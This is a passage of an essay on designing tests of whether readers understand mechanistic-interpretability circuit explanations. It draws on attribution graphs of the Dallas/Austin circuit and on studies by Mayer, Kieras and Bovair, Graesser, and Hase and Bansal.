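# Measuring whether readers understand explanations of neural network circuits

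## Circuit explanations, their formats and what a reader can get from them

A language model is a program that predicts text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. The computation takes billions of arithmetic steps, which the model learned in training and no programmer wrote. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those steps do. Its results usually explain one behaviour, namely why the model produced a particular word and not another. Some researchers publish the explanation as a diagram of causes and effects, some as prose, and many as both.

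Circuit explanations are meant to help people understand a model better. Researchers have to test readers to find out whether an explanation does this, because no measurement on the model can show what a reader has understood. Someone may follow a diagram, feel strongly that they understand, and still be unable to predict anything the model will do. A test that compares a diagram with a paragraph must not favour either format.

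### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

The models are transformers, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. They alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position with large banks of artificial neurons. A model is hard to explain neuron by neuron because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the model representing more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept cannot have its own neuron.

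Researchers therefore look for features, which are internal units or directions whose activity tracks something a person can name, such as "Texas". Most of the examples below use a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers with new units that are inactive most of the time. They then replace the neurons with these units and call the result a replacement model. The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on the average token. A person names a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

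A circuit is a set of a network's internal parts, and the causal links between them, that researchers say produces a given behaviour. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a portion of the model's whole computation that discards everything irrelevant to the output of interest. Under both definitions, a proposed circuit is a claim about the network that can be wrong.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidate next words, and "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce. Each arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has a weight

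$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. The sum works out exactly because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the model's attention at the pattern it had on the prompt. This leaves a blind spot, since the graph traces which information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it.

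Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning the least influential nodes cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by around a fifth, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers therefore group features that play the same part on a given prompt into a supernode, which the simplified diagram shows as one box. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes an acronym, and three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The three go into one box because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. On another prompt the differences between them might matter, and then grouping them would be a mistake.

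In an intervention, researchers remove, strengthen or replace an internal part of the model while it runs, and record the effect on the other parts and on the output. They need interventions because the graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses. They also report that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

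### One circuit in three formats

In the introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the sentence, or it might first find the state and then its capital. The graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut.

Researchers have since found similar circuits in other models. In a joint review by five research organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe both the two steps and the shortcuts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Arora and colleagues report much the same steps in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *MicroLens* (2026) locates "Texas" at the last token of the prompt in layer 23 of Gemma-3-4B, three layers before "Austin" appears at that token.

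As a graph, the explanation has six supernodes and an output word. Three of the supernodes respond to words in the prompt ("Dallas", "state", "capital") and one represents Texas. The other two push towards an answer: "say a capital" favours the names of capitals in general, and "say Austin" favours that one word. The paths that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists come to nine arrows:

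1. Dallas → Texas
2. state → Texas
3. capital → say a capital
4. Texas → say Austin
5. say a capital → say Austin
6. Texas → output "Austin"
7. say a capital → output "Austin"
8. say Austin → output "Austin"
9. Dallas → say Austin

A short narrative of the same circuit could run as follows.

> The word "Dallas", with some help from "state", activates the model's representation of Texas. The word "capital" makes the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, these two effects lead to "Austin". The model therefore works in two steps, from city to state and from state to capital, although "Dallas" also makes "Austin" more likely directly.

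A combined version prints the diagram and keys the prose to it.

> "Dallas" activates Texas (arrow 1), with some help from "state" (2). "Capital" activates "say a capital" (3), which prepares the model to name a capital city. Texas and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin" (4, 5), which favours the answer (8). Texas and "say a capital" also each favour the answer directly (6, 7). This is the two-step route. Arrow 9 is a shortcut from "Dallas" that skips Texas.

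All three describe one circuit, yet a reader with a question about it will fare differently depending on which version is to hand.

| Question | Graph | Narrative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model reach "Austin" in two steps? | Reader must trace it | Stated | Stated |
| Can "Dallas" favour "Austin" without Texas? | Stated (arrow 9) | Stated | Stated |
| Does Texas act on the output only through "say Austin"? | Stated: no (arrow 6) | Left open | Stated: no |
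| Does the word "capital" help to activate Texas? | Reader can infer: no such arrow | Left open | Reader can infer from the diagram |
| Must Texas and "say a capital" both be active? | Left open | Suggested ("together") | Suggested ("together") |
| How much does the shortcut contribute? | Left open | Left open | Left open |

The fourth row depends on what a reader can infer when an explanation omits a link. A diagram is supposed to show every important link, so a reader can infer from a missing arrow only that any such link was too weak to survive pruning. A paragraph may leave out a link just to be brief, so the reader can't draw the same conclusion from it.

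In the fifth row, the prose implies more than the diagram shows. Inputs to a feature add up, so two arrows into one box could mean that either input is enough or that both are necessary. Which is true depends on the weights and the threshold, which the simplified diagram omits. The word "together" suggests that both are necessary, but Lindsey and colleagues claim only that the two jointly raise the probability of "Austin".

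Published versions of the circuit differ more than these do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the model as first activating features for the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then connecting this to the fact that Austin is the capital. It concludes that the model combines independent facts rather than repeating a memorised answer. The summary omits the shortcut, so its readers have good reason to think that the answer depends wholly on Texas, which the graph gives good reason to doubt.

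The diagram is also a summary, drawn by someone who had already decided how to explain the circuit. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B and produced a graph of 1,182 features. A human annotator's published diagram for the same prompt keeps 21 of the model's features, grouped into five supernodes, and only 30 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through these features.

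### Who reads the graphs

The choice of format matters partly because reading a full graph is slow. Birardi and Paulo cite a figure of about two hours for an experienced circuit tracer to read the graph of a single prompt, and they note that short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B routinely produce graphs of 600 to 5,000 features. Anthropic likewise says that prompts of only tens of words take a few hours of human effort.

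Making the graphs, by contrast, has become easy. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that computes an attribution graph from a single prompt and lets users group its features and intervene on them. Users can also run it on the Neuronpedia website without programming. By the time of the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues, they had generated more than 7,000 graphs there, which would take one person about seven working years to read at two hours each.

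Researchers have responded by using language models to interpret circuits. Arora and colleagues' system automatically sorts features into supernodes, then has language models label each one and condense the labels into a summary. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a web application that combines a circuit graph of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, with a written explanation. A second model writes the explanation from a picture of the graph and a summary of its most active features. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the explanation describes features for articles and countries in the early layers and geographical knowledge in the late ones.

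A person who oversees a model through tools like these may never study the graph. If the machine-written paragraph omits the equivalent of arrow 9, the reader can't tell from the paragraph that anything is missing. The joint review lists the lack of objectively checkable tasks that bear directly on understanding as an open problem. Without such tasks, nobody can tell how much readers lose or gain when prose replaces the graph.

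### Remembering an explanation and being able to run it

One reader of the Dallas narrative may remember only its wording, that Dallas leads to Texas and Texas to Austin. Another who read it just as carefully may build a mental model, a working picture of the system that the reader can use to answer questions the explanation did not cover.

A retention test, which checks whether a reader can recall or recognise what the explanation said, will not separate the two readers. Both answer "Texas" when asked what the model represents between "Dallas" and "Austin". A transfer test, which checks whether a reader can use the explanation on problems it did not discuss, can separate them. It might ask what happens inside the model when the prompt instead asks for the largest city of the state containing Dallas. The narrative doesn't cover this case, so the first reader has nothing to repeat. The second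 reader can reason that "Dallas" and "state" are still present, so Texas should become active as before. The word "capital" is gone, so "say a capital" has lost its input. "Austin" should therefore lose one of its supports but keep two others, Texas and the shortcut.

Readers can use a mental model only if they remember its parts. The wording of a question doesn't determine whether it tests memory or the mental model, because that also depends on which explanation the reader saw. For example, a reader who saw arrow 6 can recall whether Texas acts directly on the output, while a reader who saw only the narrative has to guess.

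A reader who applies the graph to a new prompt also goes beyond what it covers. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues describes attribution graphs as execution traces, which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 on one occasion but not directly how it adds in general. Sometimes the same steps do apply to a new prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland", they obtained a graph of the same shape, with California and Sacramento in the corresponding boxes. They could even make the model answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas prompt by swapping in the California features. But a reader can't be sure from a single graph that the model will use the same steps on the next prompt.

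### The explanation key and the model key

An examiner can mark the "largest city" answer against what the explanation implies (the explanation key) or against what the model does (the model key). The explanation key measures whether the reader understands the explanation, whereas the model key measures whether they understand the model, and a reader can understand either without understanding the other.

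When a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. Most adults understand that explanation perfectly. However, Anthropic found two parallel paths inside the model, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. Suppose a test asks whether the model must finish the units before it can settle the tens. The correct answer is yes if the answer key is based on the explanation, but no if it is based on the model's behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the last digits, the path for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact and the model still gave an answer in the nineties. A reader who got full marks on the first key would therefore fail on the second, because the explanation misled them.

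The explanation there lacked faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's computation. If an explanation were complete and perfectly faithful, the two keys would agree on every question. Real circuit explanations fall short of this even when researchers have tested them. In the same experiment, suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98, as though the units digits were 9 and 9. A reader who had grasped the pattern would expect suppressing the 9 in 59 to leave 6 and 6 and would predict 92, but the model answered 91.

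When a language model writes the explanation, it can introduce further errors. Eidt and Feldhus used software to check each claim in their generated circuit overviews against the data behind the graph, and 45 of 46 passed. This check does not test whether the graph agrees with the model, which they tested separately with interventions.

The right key depends on the purpose of the test. A test that compares how well a diagram and a paragraph convey the same circuit can use the explanation key, so that the circuit's errors don't affect readers' marks. A test of whether circuit explanations help people oversee a model needs the model key. Low marks on the model key alone are hard to interpret, because either a confused reader or a wrong explanation could cause them.

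### What would count as evidence

Three terms from testing theory apply whichever answer key an examiner chooses. Validity is the extent to which a test's scores reflect what it is meant to measure, which here is understanding of the circuit and not, for instance, prior knowledge of American geography. Reliability is the extent to which the same reader would get about the same score on another day, with similar questions or from another marker. A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that the test cannot show differences between groups.

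A ceiling effect can make a user study's results hard to interpret, as in the study by Eidt and Feldhus. They gave 18 computer science students three multiple-choice questions on each of the application's three pages. Novices averaged 95 per cent, students with intermediate experience 98 per cent and experts 100 per cent. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that their explanations lowered the barrier for beginners, but questions that were easy for everybody would have produced the same figures.

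People who evaluate explanations differ over what a good test would ask readers to do, and their positions fall into four views:

- Readers show understanding when they solve new problems that the explanation did not discuss.
- Readers show it when they predict what the model will output on a given input, or how the output will change with the input.
- Readers show it when they predict what happens after someone removes, strengthens or replaces an internal part of the model.
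- Readers' own ratings of an explanation, or grades that a language model assigns to it, are evidence enough for many purposes.

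## The view that understanding shows in solving new problems

Richard Mayer, an educational psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has studied for decades how people come to understand pumps, brakes and lightning storms. In *The Promise of Multimedia Learning* (2008), he treats retention tests as measures of remembering and transfer tests as measures of understanding. On this view, someone who recites a circuit explanation has shown only that they remember it.

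One reason for this view is that people can read an explanation and still be unable to use it. *Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, 1997) describes a student with no background in meteorology who reads 600 words on how lightning storms develop, with every cause and effect spelled out. A few minutes later, the student cannot answer a question that requires reasoning about the passage, and does no better than a student who never read it.

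Mayer's explanation is that readers build different things from the same words. After a lesson on pumps, one reader may remember only a description (air comes out because somebody pressed the handle), and another may remember a rule (the harder the press, the more air). A third has a mental model, in which a change in one part changes the next, and can say that air leaves because the pressure inside the cylinder is higher than outside. Readers could respond to an explanation of the Dallas circuit in the same three ways. "It says 'Austin' because the prompt mentions Dallas" is a description, and "given a city, it names the capital of that city's state" is a rule. Neither would help a reader work out why the model gave a wrong answer, because neither contains any parts that could fail. Mayer cites an experiment with Bromage in which students read about cameras. Those who later solved problems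 well tended to remember how a change in one part affected another, rather than descriptions or rules.

Mayer therefore gives both tests and interprets the scores together. Poor retention with poor transfer means that the student learned nothing. Good retention with poor transfer indicates rote learning. For example, a student might list most of the eight steps by which a car's brakes work but be unable to suggest why the brakes might fail. Good scores on both tests indicate what Mayer calls meaningful learning.

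Mayer's scheme has no name for poor retention with good transfer. This pattern could well occur with circuits, because a reader who already knows a lot about language models may give sensible answers to transfer questions without having taken in the explanation. The retention score is therefore useful even to an examiner who cares only about understanding.

### The tire-pump test

Mayer's best-known lesson is a 30-second narrated animation of a bicycle pump. The narrator explains that pulling up the handle raises the piston, opens the inlet valve and closes the outlet valve, so that air enters the cylinder. Pushing the handle down reverses this and drives the air out through the hose. Students then write as many answers as they can to three types of question. Mayer gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers for each type.

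| Type | Question | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | How could you make the pump more reliable? | Airtight seals; a backup system | Better materials |
| Redesign | How could you make it move more air, faster? | A larger cylinder; pressing harder | Following the directions |
| Troubleshooting | You work the handle several times and no air comes out. What could be wrong? | A hole in the cylinder; a stuck valve | The pump is broken |
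| Explaining why | Why does air enter the pump, and why does it leave? | A vacuum draws it in; compression forces it out | Air is pushed out |

An acceptable answer has to be both correct and creative. Most unacceptable answers are true but too general to show that the student understands pumps. Better materials, for example, might well make a pump more reliable, but the same is true of many other machines. The lesson never mentions holes or seals, so to think of them a student has to picture the pump working and ask where the air could escape.

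The score is the number of acceptable answers across all the questions. A student who suggests a larger cylinder, a stuck valve and a hole, and mentions compression, scores four. Because students can always think of another answer, a ceiling effect is unlikely. *Effects of Animation and Narration on Recall and Problem-Solving Performance* reused the pump questions, along with a matching set on brass instruments, and capped the total at 14 points. The average was about five, which leaves far more room for differences to show than the near-perfect scores in Eidt and Feldhus's study.

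### Words with pictures against words alone

Mayer's group used tests of this kind to find out whether pictures help. In each experiment some students received an explanation in words and pictures, and others received only the words. Mayer expresses the advantage as a ratio of the two average scores:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{mean score with words and pictures}}{\text{mean score with words alone}} - 1$$

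In eight comparisons covering pumps, brakes and electrical generators, Mayer found advantages of between 52 and 110 per cent, with a median of 78 per cent. The median was 97 per cent for the three comparisons that used narrated animation and 65 per cent for the five that used printed text with illustrations. When scores are low, even a small gain in answers is a large percentage gain. For example, going from 2 acceptable answers to 3.6 is an advantage of 80 per cent. Three of the eight figures also count only students who knew little about machines, and these students gained most from the pictures.

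A later summary, *Research-Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction* (Mayer, 2023), avoids the problem with percentages by using an effect size, $d$, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. The median $d$ over 13 comparisons was 1.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had words and graphics did better than about 91 per cent of those who had only words. That is a very large effect for a change in teaching materials, although all 13 comparisons come from Mayer and close colleagues.

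None of these comparisons can rank a diagram against a paragraph, because every group received the words. A few experiments included students who saw only pictures. *Animations Need Narrations* (Mayer and Anderson, 1991) reports a follow-up experiment in which students who saw the animation without the words solved fewer problems than those who had both. Childress describes a 1992 experiment by the same researchers that added a retention test. All the groups that had a lesson remembered about equally well, and better than a group that had none. The transfer test showed a difference between formats that the retention scores did not show. Only the students who saw and heard the explanation at the same time did better on it than the untaught group, while those who had just the animation or just the narration did not.

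This is good evidence for using transfer tests, and some evidence that a circuit graph with a narrative would work better than a narrative alone. It is weaker evidence about a circuit graph on its own, because the pump animation contained no words, whereas the boxes in the Dallas graph have labels such as "say a capital". Mayer recommends labels and captions for this kind of picture, so a labelled graph might do better than the animation did.

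Another laboratory may also find smaller effects. Childress compared students who saw and heard a lesson at the same time with students who received the words and pictures one after the other. Mayer reports an advantage for the simultaneous version in all eight tests, with a median effect size of 1.31. Childress found no significant difference in either recall or problem-solving. The rerun differed from Mayer's work in that Childress's students saw the lesson once instead of three times, and a slow computer sometimes clipped the narration.

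### Working out how to operate an unfamiliar device

People can show transfer in their actions as well as in written answers. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) asked 40 participants to make a light flash on a control panel of switches, buttons and indicator lights. Half of them first studied a diagram and a text that explained how the device worked, and had to pass a quiz on them. The explanation presented the panel as a weapon control from *Star Trek*: power flows from the ship through a booster into two energy stores, and a selector connects one of the stores to the weapon. The other half, the rote group, received no explanation. Everyone then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

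The people who had studied the explanation learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group, and later performed 80 per cent of the test trials correctly, compared with 67 per cent. The explanation took 19 minutes to learn and saved 13, so it did not save time overall.

The short cuts are better evidence of understanding. Kieras and Bovair deliberately made four of the ten procedures longer than necessary, and did not teach anyone the short cuts. For example, when the booster's light stays off, no power can reach the weapon, so an operator can report the fault at once and skip the firing steps. A week after the training, people who had studied the explanation took a short cut on 48 per cent of the trials that allowed one, compared with 16 per cent for the rote group. A computer logged every switch and button press, so the result did not depend on a marker's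 judgement of written answers.

The explanation also led people to make some mistakes. Some did not press the firing button because they wrongly believed that the device could not work. This mistake made up 28 per cent of the errors in the group with the explanation, but only 5 per cent in the rote group.

In a second experiment, ten new participants had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the explanation needed an average of 7.4 actions to find their first procedure, which takes at least seven. Four of the other five began with a procedure that takes five actions, and they needed an average of 26. These participants pressed buttons in combinations that made no sense given how the device worked, and some suspected the experimenter of changing the rules. On the first run through the malfunctions, the group that had studied the explanation averaged 9.2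 actions per malfunction and the other group averaged 23.1. By the last run the averages were nearly equal, at 8.4 and 8.2.

People who search by trial and error can eventually perform as well as people who reason from an explanation, so a transfer test has to measure how people perform when they first see a problem. The same would be true of circuits, because a reader who tries enough prompts can learn how the model behaves without the explanation.

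In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) investigated which part of the explanation had helped readers. Thirty people each read one of four versions of the explanation, then tried to discover the procedures. Some versions described which control was on which path of the power flow, and some included the *Star Trek* story.

| | Without the story | With the story |
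|---|---|---|
| Without the controls and paths | 24.3 actions | 17.7 actions |
| With the controls and paths | 6.3 actions | 6.3 actions |

Knowing the connections made a large difference, but the story made no significant difference, even though the version with the story but not the connections also covered the imaginary weapon's physical principles. With only five people in each of the upper two groups, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest benefit from the story.

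For circuits, these experiments suggest that the arrows matter more to a reader than a general lesson on how transformers work. The analogy is limited because power in the control panel either flows along a path or does not, whereas the arrows in the Dallas graph do not show how their effects combine. The experiments also did not compare formats, since the people who learned how the controls were connected had both a diagram and a text.

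Kieras and Bovair conclude that an explanation helps only when people need to infer something and can infer it from the explanation. Nearly everyone can make a phone call, for instance, without understanding the telephone network. An examiner should therefore choose problems to which the circuit explanation is relevant. Otherwise, readers who understood it will do no better than anyone else.

### Asking the right question when a device fails

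Art Graesser and Brent Olde of the University of Memphis scored people's questions rather than their answers. According to the website Global Cognition, more than a hundred students had to troubleshoot six common devices, including a cylinder lock, a toaster and a dishwasher. In the lock problem, the key turns but the bolt does not move. A question about the cam, which should draw back the bolt as the key turns, counts as good because a broken cam would explain the failure. A question about the pins does not, because the key could not have turned unless the pins had moved out of its way. Students who understood the devices better did not ask more questions, but more of their questions identified a plausible fault.

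The Memphis group repeated the test in 2005 with 40 students, five devices and an eye-tracker. The students had three minutes to read an illustrated text about each device, then 90 seconds to ask questions about a breakdown with the text still in view. The number of questions that identified a plausible fault had a correlation of 0.45 with scores on a separate comprehension test. The total number of questions had a correlation of only 0.20 with those scores, and the time students spent looking at the faulty parts had a correlation of 0.50.

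The eye movements also help to separate reasoning from lucky guesses. In the three seconds before asking a good question, students with more technical knowledge directed 13.6 per cent of their glances at the faulty parts, compared with about 7.4 per cent expected by chance. For students with less technical knowledge, the figure was 6.4 per cent, so some of their good questions may have been guesses.

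The breakdown test can identify people who understand a device, but it can't show by itself that an explanation produced their understanding. Every student read the same texts, so differences in comprehension came largely from differences among the students themselves. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.54 with scores on a military aptitude test of technical knowledge. To show an explanation's effect, an experimenter would have to give different explanations to randomly chosen groups.

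Questions seem much less informative about understanding when nothing has broken down. In *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, Person, Graesser and colleagues analysed 44 tutoring sessions on research methods and found that the quality of students' answers was the most reliable sign of understanding, while the quality of their questions was only a marginal one. A breakdown may help because it gives everyone the same puzzle to solve. For a circuit, the equivalent of a breakdown is a wrong answer from the model.

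### Retention and transfer items for the Dallas circuit

The following items apply Mayer's question types to the Dallas circuit. They rely only on links that appear in the graph, the narrative and the combined version alike, and answers are marked against the explanation key.

Retention items:

1. Write down every step you remember between the prompt and the answer. *One point for each of five links, in any wording: "Dallas" activates Texas; "state" helps to activate Texas; "capital" favours the names of capitals; Texas and the push towards capitals together favour "Austin"; "Dallas" also favours "Austin" directly.*
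2. Which word in the prompt, besides "Dallas", helps to activate Texas? *One point for "state".*

Transfer items:

1. Troubleshooting: Given the same prompt, the model answers "Sacramento". What could have gone wrong inside it? Give as many possibilities as you can. *One point, up to a maximum of two, for each specific failure that could lead to the capital of another state. Examples: "Dallas" activated California instead of Texas; Texas stayed inactive, so the push towards capitals had no state to go with. No point for "the model got confused". No point for a failure of the push towards capitals, because Sacramento is a capital.*
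2. Redesign: Suppose you wanted "Dallas" to affect the answer only by way of Texas. What, if anything, would you change inside the model? *One point for removing or weakening the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". No point for "nothing" or "train it on more geography".*
3. Explaining why: Houston is in Texas too. Why does the model prefer "Austin"? *One point for the idea that "capital" separately favours the names of capitals, so that "Austin" has support from two sources. No point for "because Austin is the capital of Texas", which is a fact about Texas and leaves out the model.*

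A reader with five or six retention points and no transfer points fits Mayer's description of rote learning. The "Sacramento" item is like the broken lock because a good diagnosis must be consistent with what evidently still works. One of its model answers would also be correct under the model key, since Lindsey and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" by swapping in the California features. The other follows from the explanation, but only an experiment could show whether the model would fail that way.

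That item is limited to two points because a reader who saw the graph could also blame the "say Austin" box, which is not in the narrative, and could otherwise get an extra point for it. The limit reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because that reader still has more ways to reach two points.

The retention items should come first. Among Childress's students, those who took the problem-solving test first recalled an average of 3.5 of the ten actions in a lesson, compared with 4.7 for those who began with recall. Problem-solving scores were nearly the same in either order (5.0 and 5.2). Readers should also see the transfer items one at a time, because the last one mentions Houston and Texas, which could help them answer the first.

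### Fluency, markers and short tests

A test that rewards people for listing possibilities may also reward them for writing fluently. Mayer's scoring partly addresses this problem because markers count acceptable ideas and ignore style, and a cap on points limits how much a prolific writer can gain. Random assignment helps more when the aim is to compare formats. If readers are randomly given either the graph or the narrative, fluent writers will be about equally common in both groups, so their fluency will add noise to the comparison but not bias it. Random assignment does not prevent bias if one format makes fluent answers easier to write, as prose might by giving readers sentences to reuse. It also does not help an examiner judge whether a particular person has understood.

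Prior knowledge raises the same difficulty, and random assignment again keeps the comparison between groups fair. To measure how much of a score comes from the explanation, the examiner also needs a control group that never sees it. If many people in that group correctly explain why the model prefers "Austin" to "Houston", the item measures general knowledge or common sense, and the examiner should drop it.

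Open answers also need markers who agree with one another. In Childress's study, two judges worked from lists of acceptable answers without knowing which lesson a student had seen. They agreed on 95 per cent of the problem-solving marks and 96 per cent of the recall marks. In the 2005 breakdown study, judges agreed at least 90 per cent of the time on whether a question identified a plausible fault, but only 75 per cent of the time on where one question or idea ended and the next began. Such disagreements can change a score that is a count, so the marking rules for circuits should say when two answers count as one, as with "it thought Dallas was in California" and "it picked the wrong state".

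Markers will probably find it harder to agree on answers about circuits than on answers about pumps. The effect of a stuck valve is well known, but specialists may disagree about what would happen if the Texas features stayed inactive. Two markers using the same list can also agree perfectly on an answer that is wrong about the model. The best remedy is for researchers to settle doubtful answers before the test by intervening on the model's features.

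The most serious objection is that three or four questions make a short test. A standard formula from testing theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows how reliability grows with the number of items. If any two items have a correlation of $r$ on average, a test of $k$ such items has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.3, a three-item test has a reliability of 0.56 and a ten-item test has a reliability of 0.81, where 1 would mean that scores contain no random error. A reliability of 0.56 is too low to judge an individual reader. The three-item test can still compare groups, since random errors tend to cancel out across many people, but a real difference between formats will look about a quarter smaller than it is. To detect that difference, an experimenter would need nearly 80 per cent more readers than with a perfectly reliable test.

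Kieras and Bovair avoided the problem by collecting 48 test trials from nearly every participant, which was practical because the computer scored them. Written transfer questions take longer to answer and mark, and a circuit as small as the Dallas one provides only a few good questions. A longer test would have to draw its questions from several circuits, which would also show whether a format helps in general or only suits one example.

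## The view that understanding shows in predicting the model's outputs

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops explanations of AI systems for the people who use them, often use a simpler task than Mayer's open questions. They show readers an explanation and ask them to predict what the model will do. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output on a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader knows the output on one input and either predicts how a change to the input will affect the output or chooses a change that will produce a stated output. For the Dallas circuit, a researcher might tell readers that the model's output is "Austin" and ask them to predict the output when "Oakland" replaces "Dallas".

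Prediction tests have three advantages. Readers must commit to an answer that can be wrong, so they get no credit for only feeling that they understand. Scoring needs no judge, because the examiner can run the model and compare its output with the reader's answer. The task also resembles how people want to use explanations, since someone overseeing a model needs to know what it will do on inputs nobody has tried.

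People can feel that they understand a model better without getting better at predicting its outputs. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations tended to improve people's own sense of understanding but had mixed effects on objective measures such as forward simulation, in which people predict the model's outputs.

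### From a definition to an experiment

Both tests go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which criticized researchers for judging interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". The paper proposed tests at three levels of realism. In the most realistic, experts use the explanation in their real work, as when doctors make diagnoses. The least realistic involve no people and measure a formal property of the explanation, such as how few features it uses. Simulation tests lie in between because they use real people but simplified tasks, so researchers can recruit the general public.

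In their definition of forward simulation, the reader must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". A person who answers "Austin" because Austin is the capital of Texas has used their own knowledge of geography, and is marked correct only because the model also outputs "Austin".

Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that prediction matters for safety because nobody can list, and so test in advance, every situation in which a complex system might fail. An explanation that lets people predict outputs would help them anticipate some of the failures that testing misses.

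Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned the definitions into a careful experiment. They noticed that forward simulation is trivial if readers see an explanation of the very output they have to predict, since many explanations give the output away. They therefore kept the explained examples apart from the test items. Their forward test had four steps:

1. Readers study 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
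2. They predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the inputs in step 2 a second time.

In the counterfactual test, readers saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output on the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. In both tests, the measure of an explanation is

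$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy after explanations} - \text{accuracy before explanations}.$$

Hase and Bansal also balanced both tests so that readers could not score well by following a simple rule. The model was wrong on half of the inputs in the forward test, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the model's output, so a reader who always answered "no change" would also score 50 per cent.

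The readers, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the gain in percentage points for five kinds of explanation, first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Explanation | What readers saw | Income records | Film reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
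|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The most important words or attributes, with weights | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A condition under which the prediction nearly always holds | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that reverses the prediction | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | All of these together | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

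Only LIME's gain on the income records and the prototype's gain in the counterfactual test are statistically significant. LIME's true gain could plausibly be between 2 and 20 points, and even if no explanation worked, about one of twenty estimates would look significant by chance. The small gains don't prove that those explanations failed, because their margins of error are just as wide.

One weakness of the design is that readers studied the 16 examples twice, so some of the gain in the forward test could come from the extra study rather than the explanations. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown whether it did. Comparisons between the five methods are more reliable, because all readers studied the examples twice.

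One film review helps explain why so many of the gains were small. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the Anchor explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the model classified it as negative. The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help readers with the altered one. Only 7 of 13 readers predicted the change after seeing explanations of some kind.

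### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Hase and Bansal scored readers' answers against the model's actual outputs, so a poor score could mean either that the reader was confused or that the explanation was wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how wrong the explanation was.

The 200 participants looked at a jagged line on a chart and predicted whether a fictitious AI would call it Class A or Class B. The researchers drew each line as a random walk and added either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) that covered 15 per cent of its length. The random walk also produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not tell from the line alone or from general knowledge which one determined the class. Coloured shading showed which part of the line had decided the classification, but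 not whether that part held a peak or a valley.

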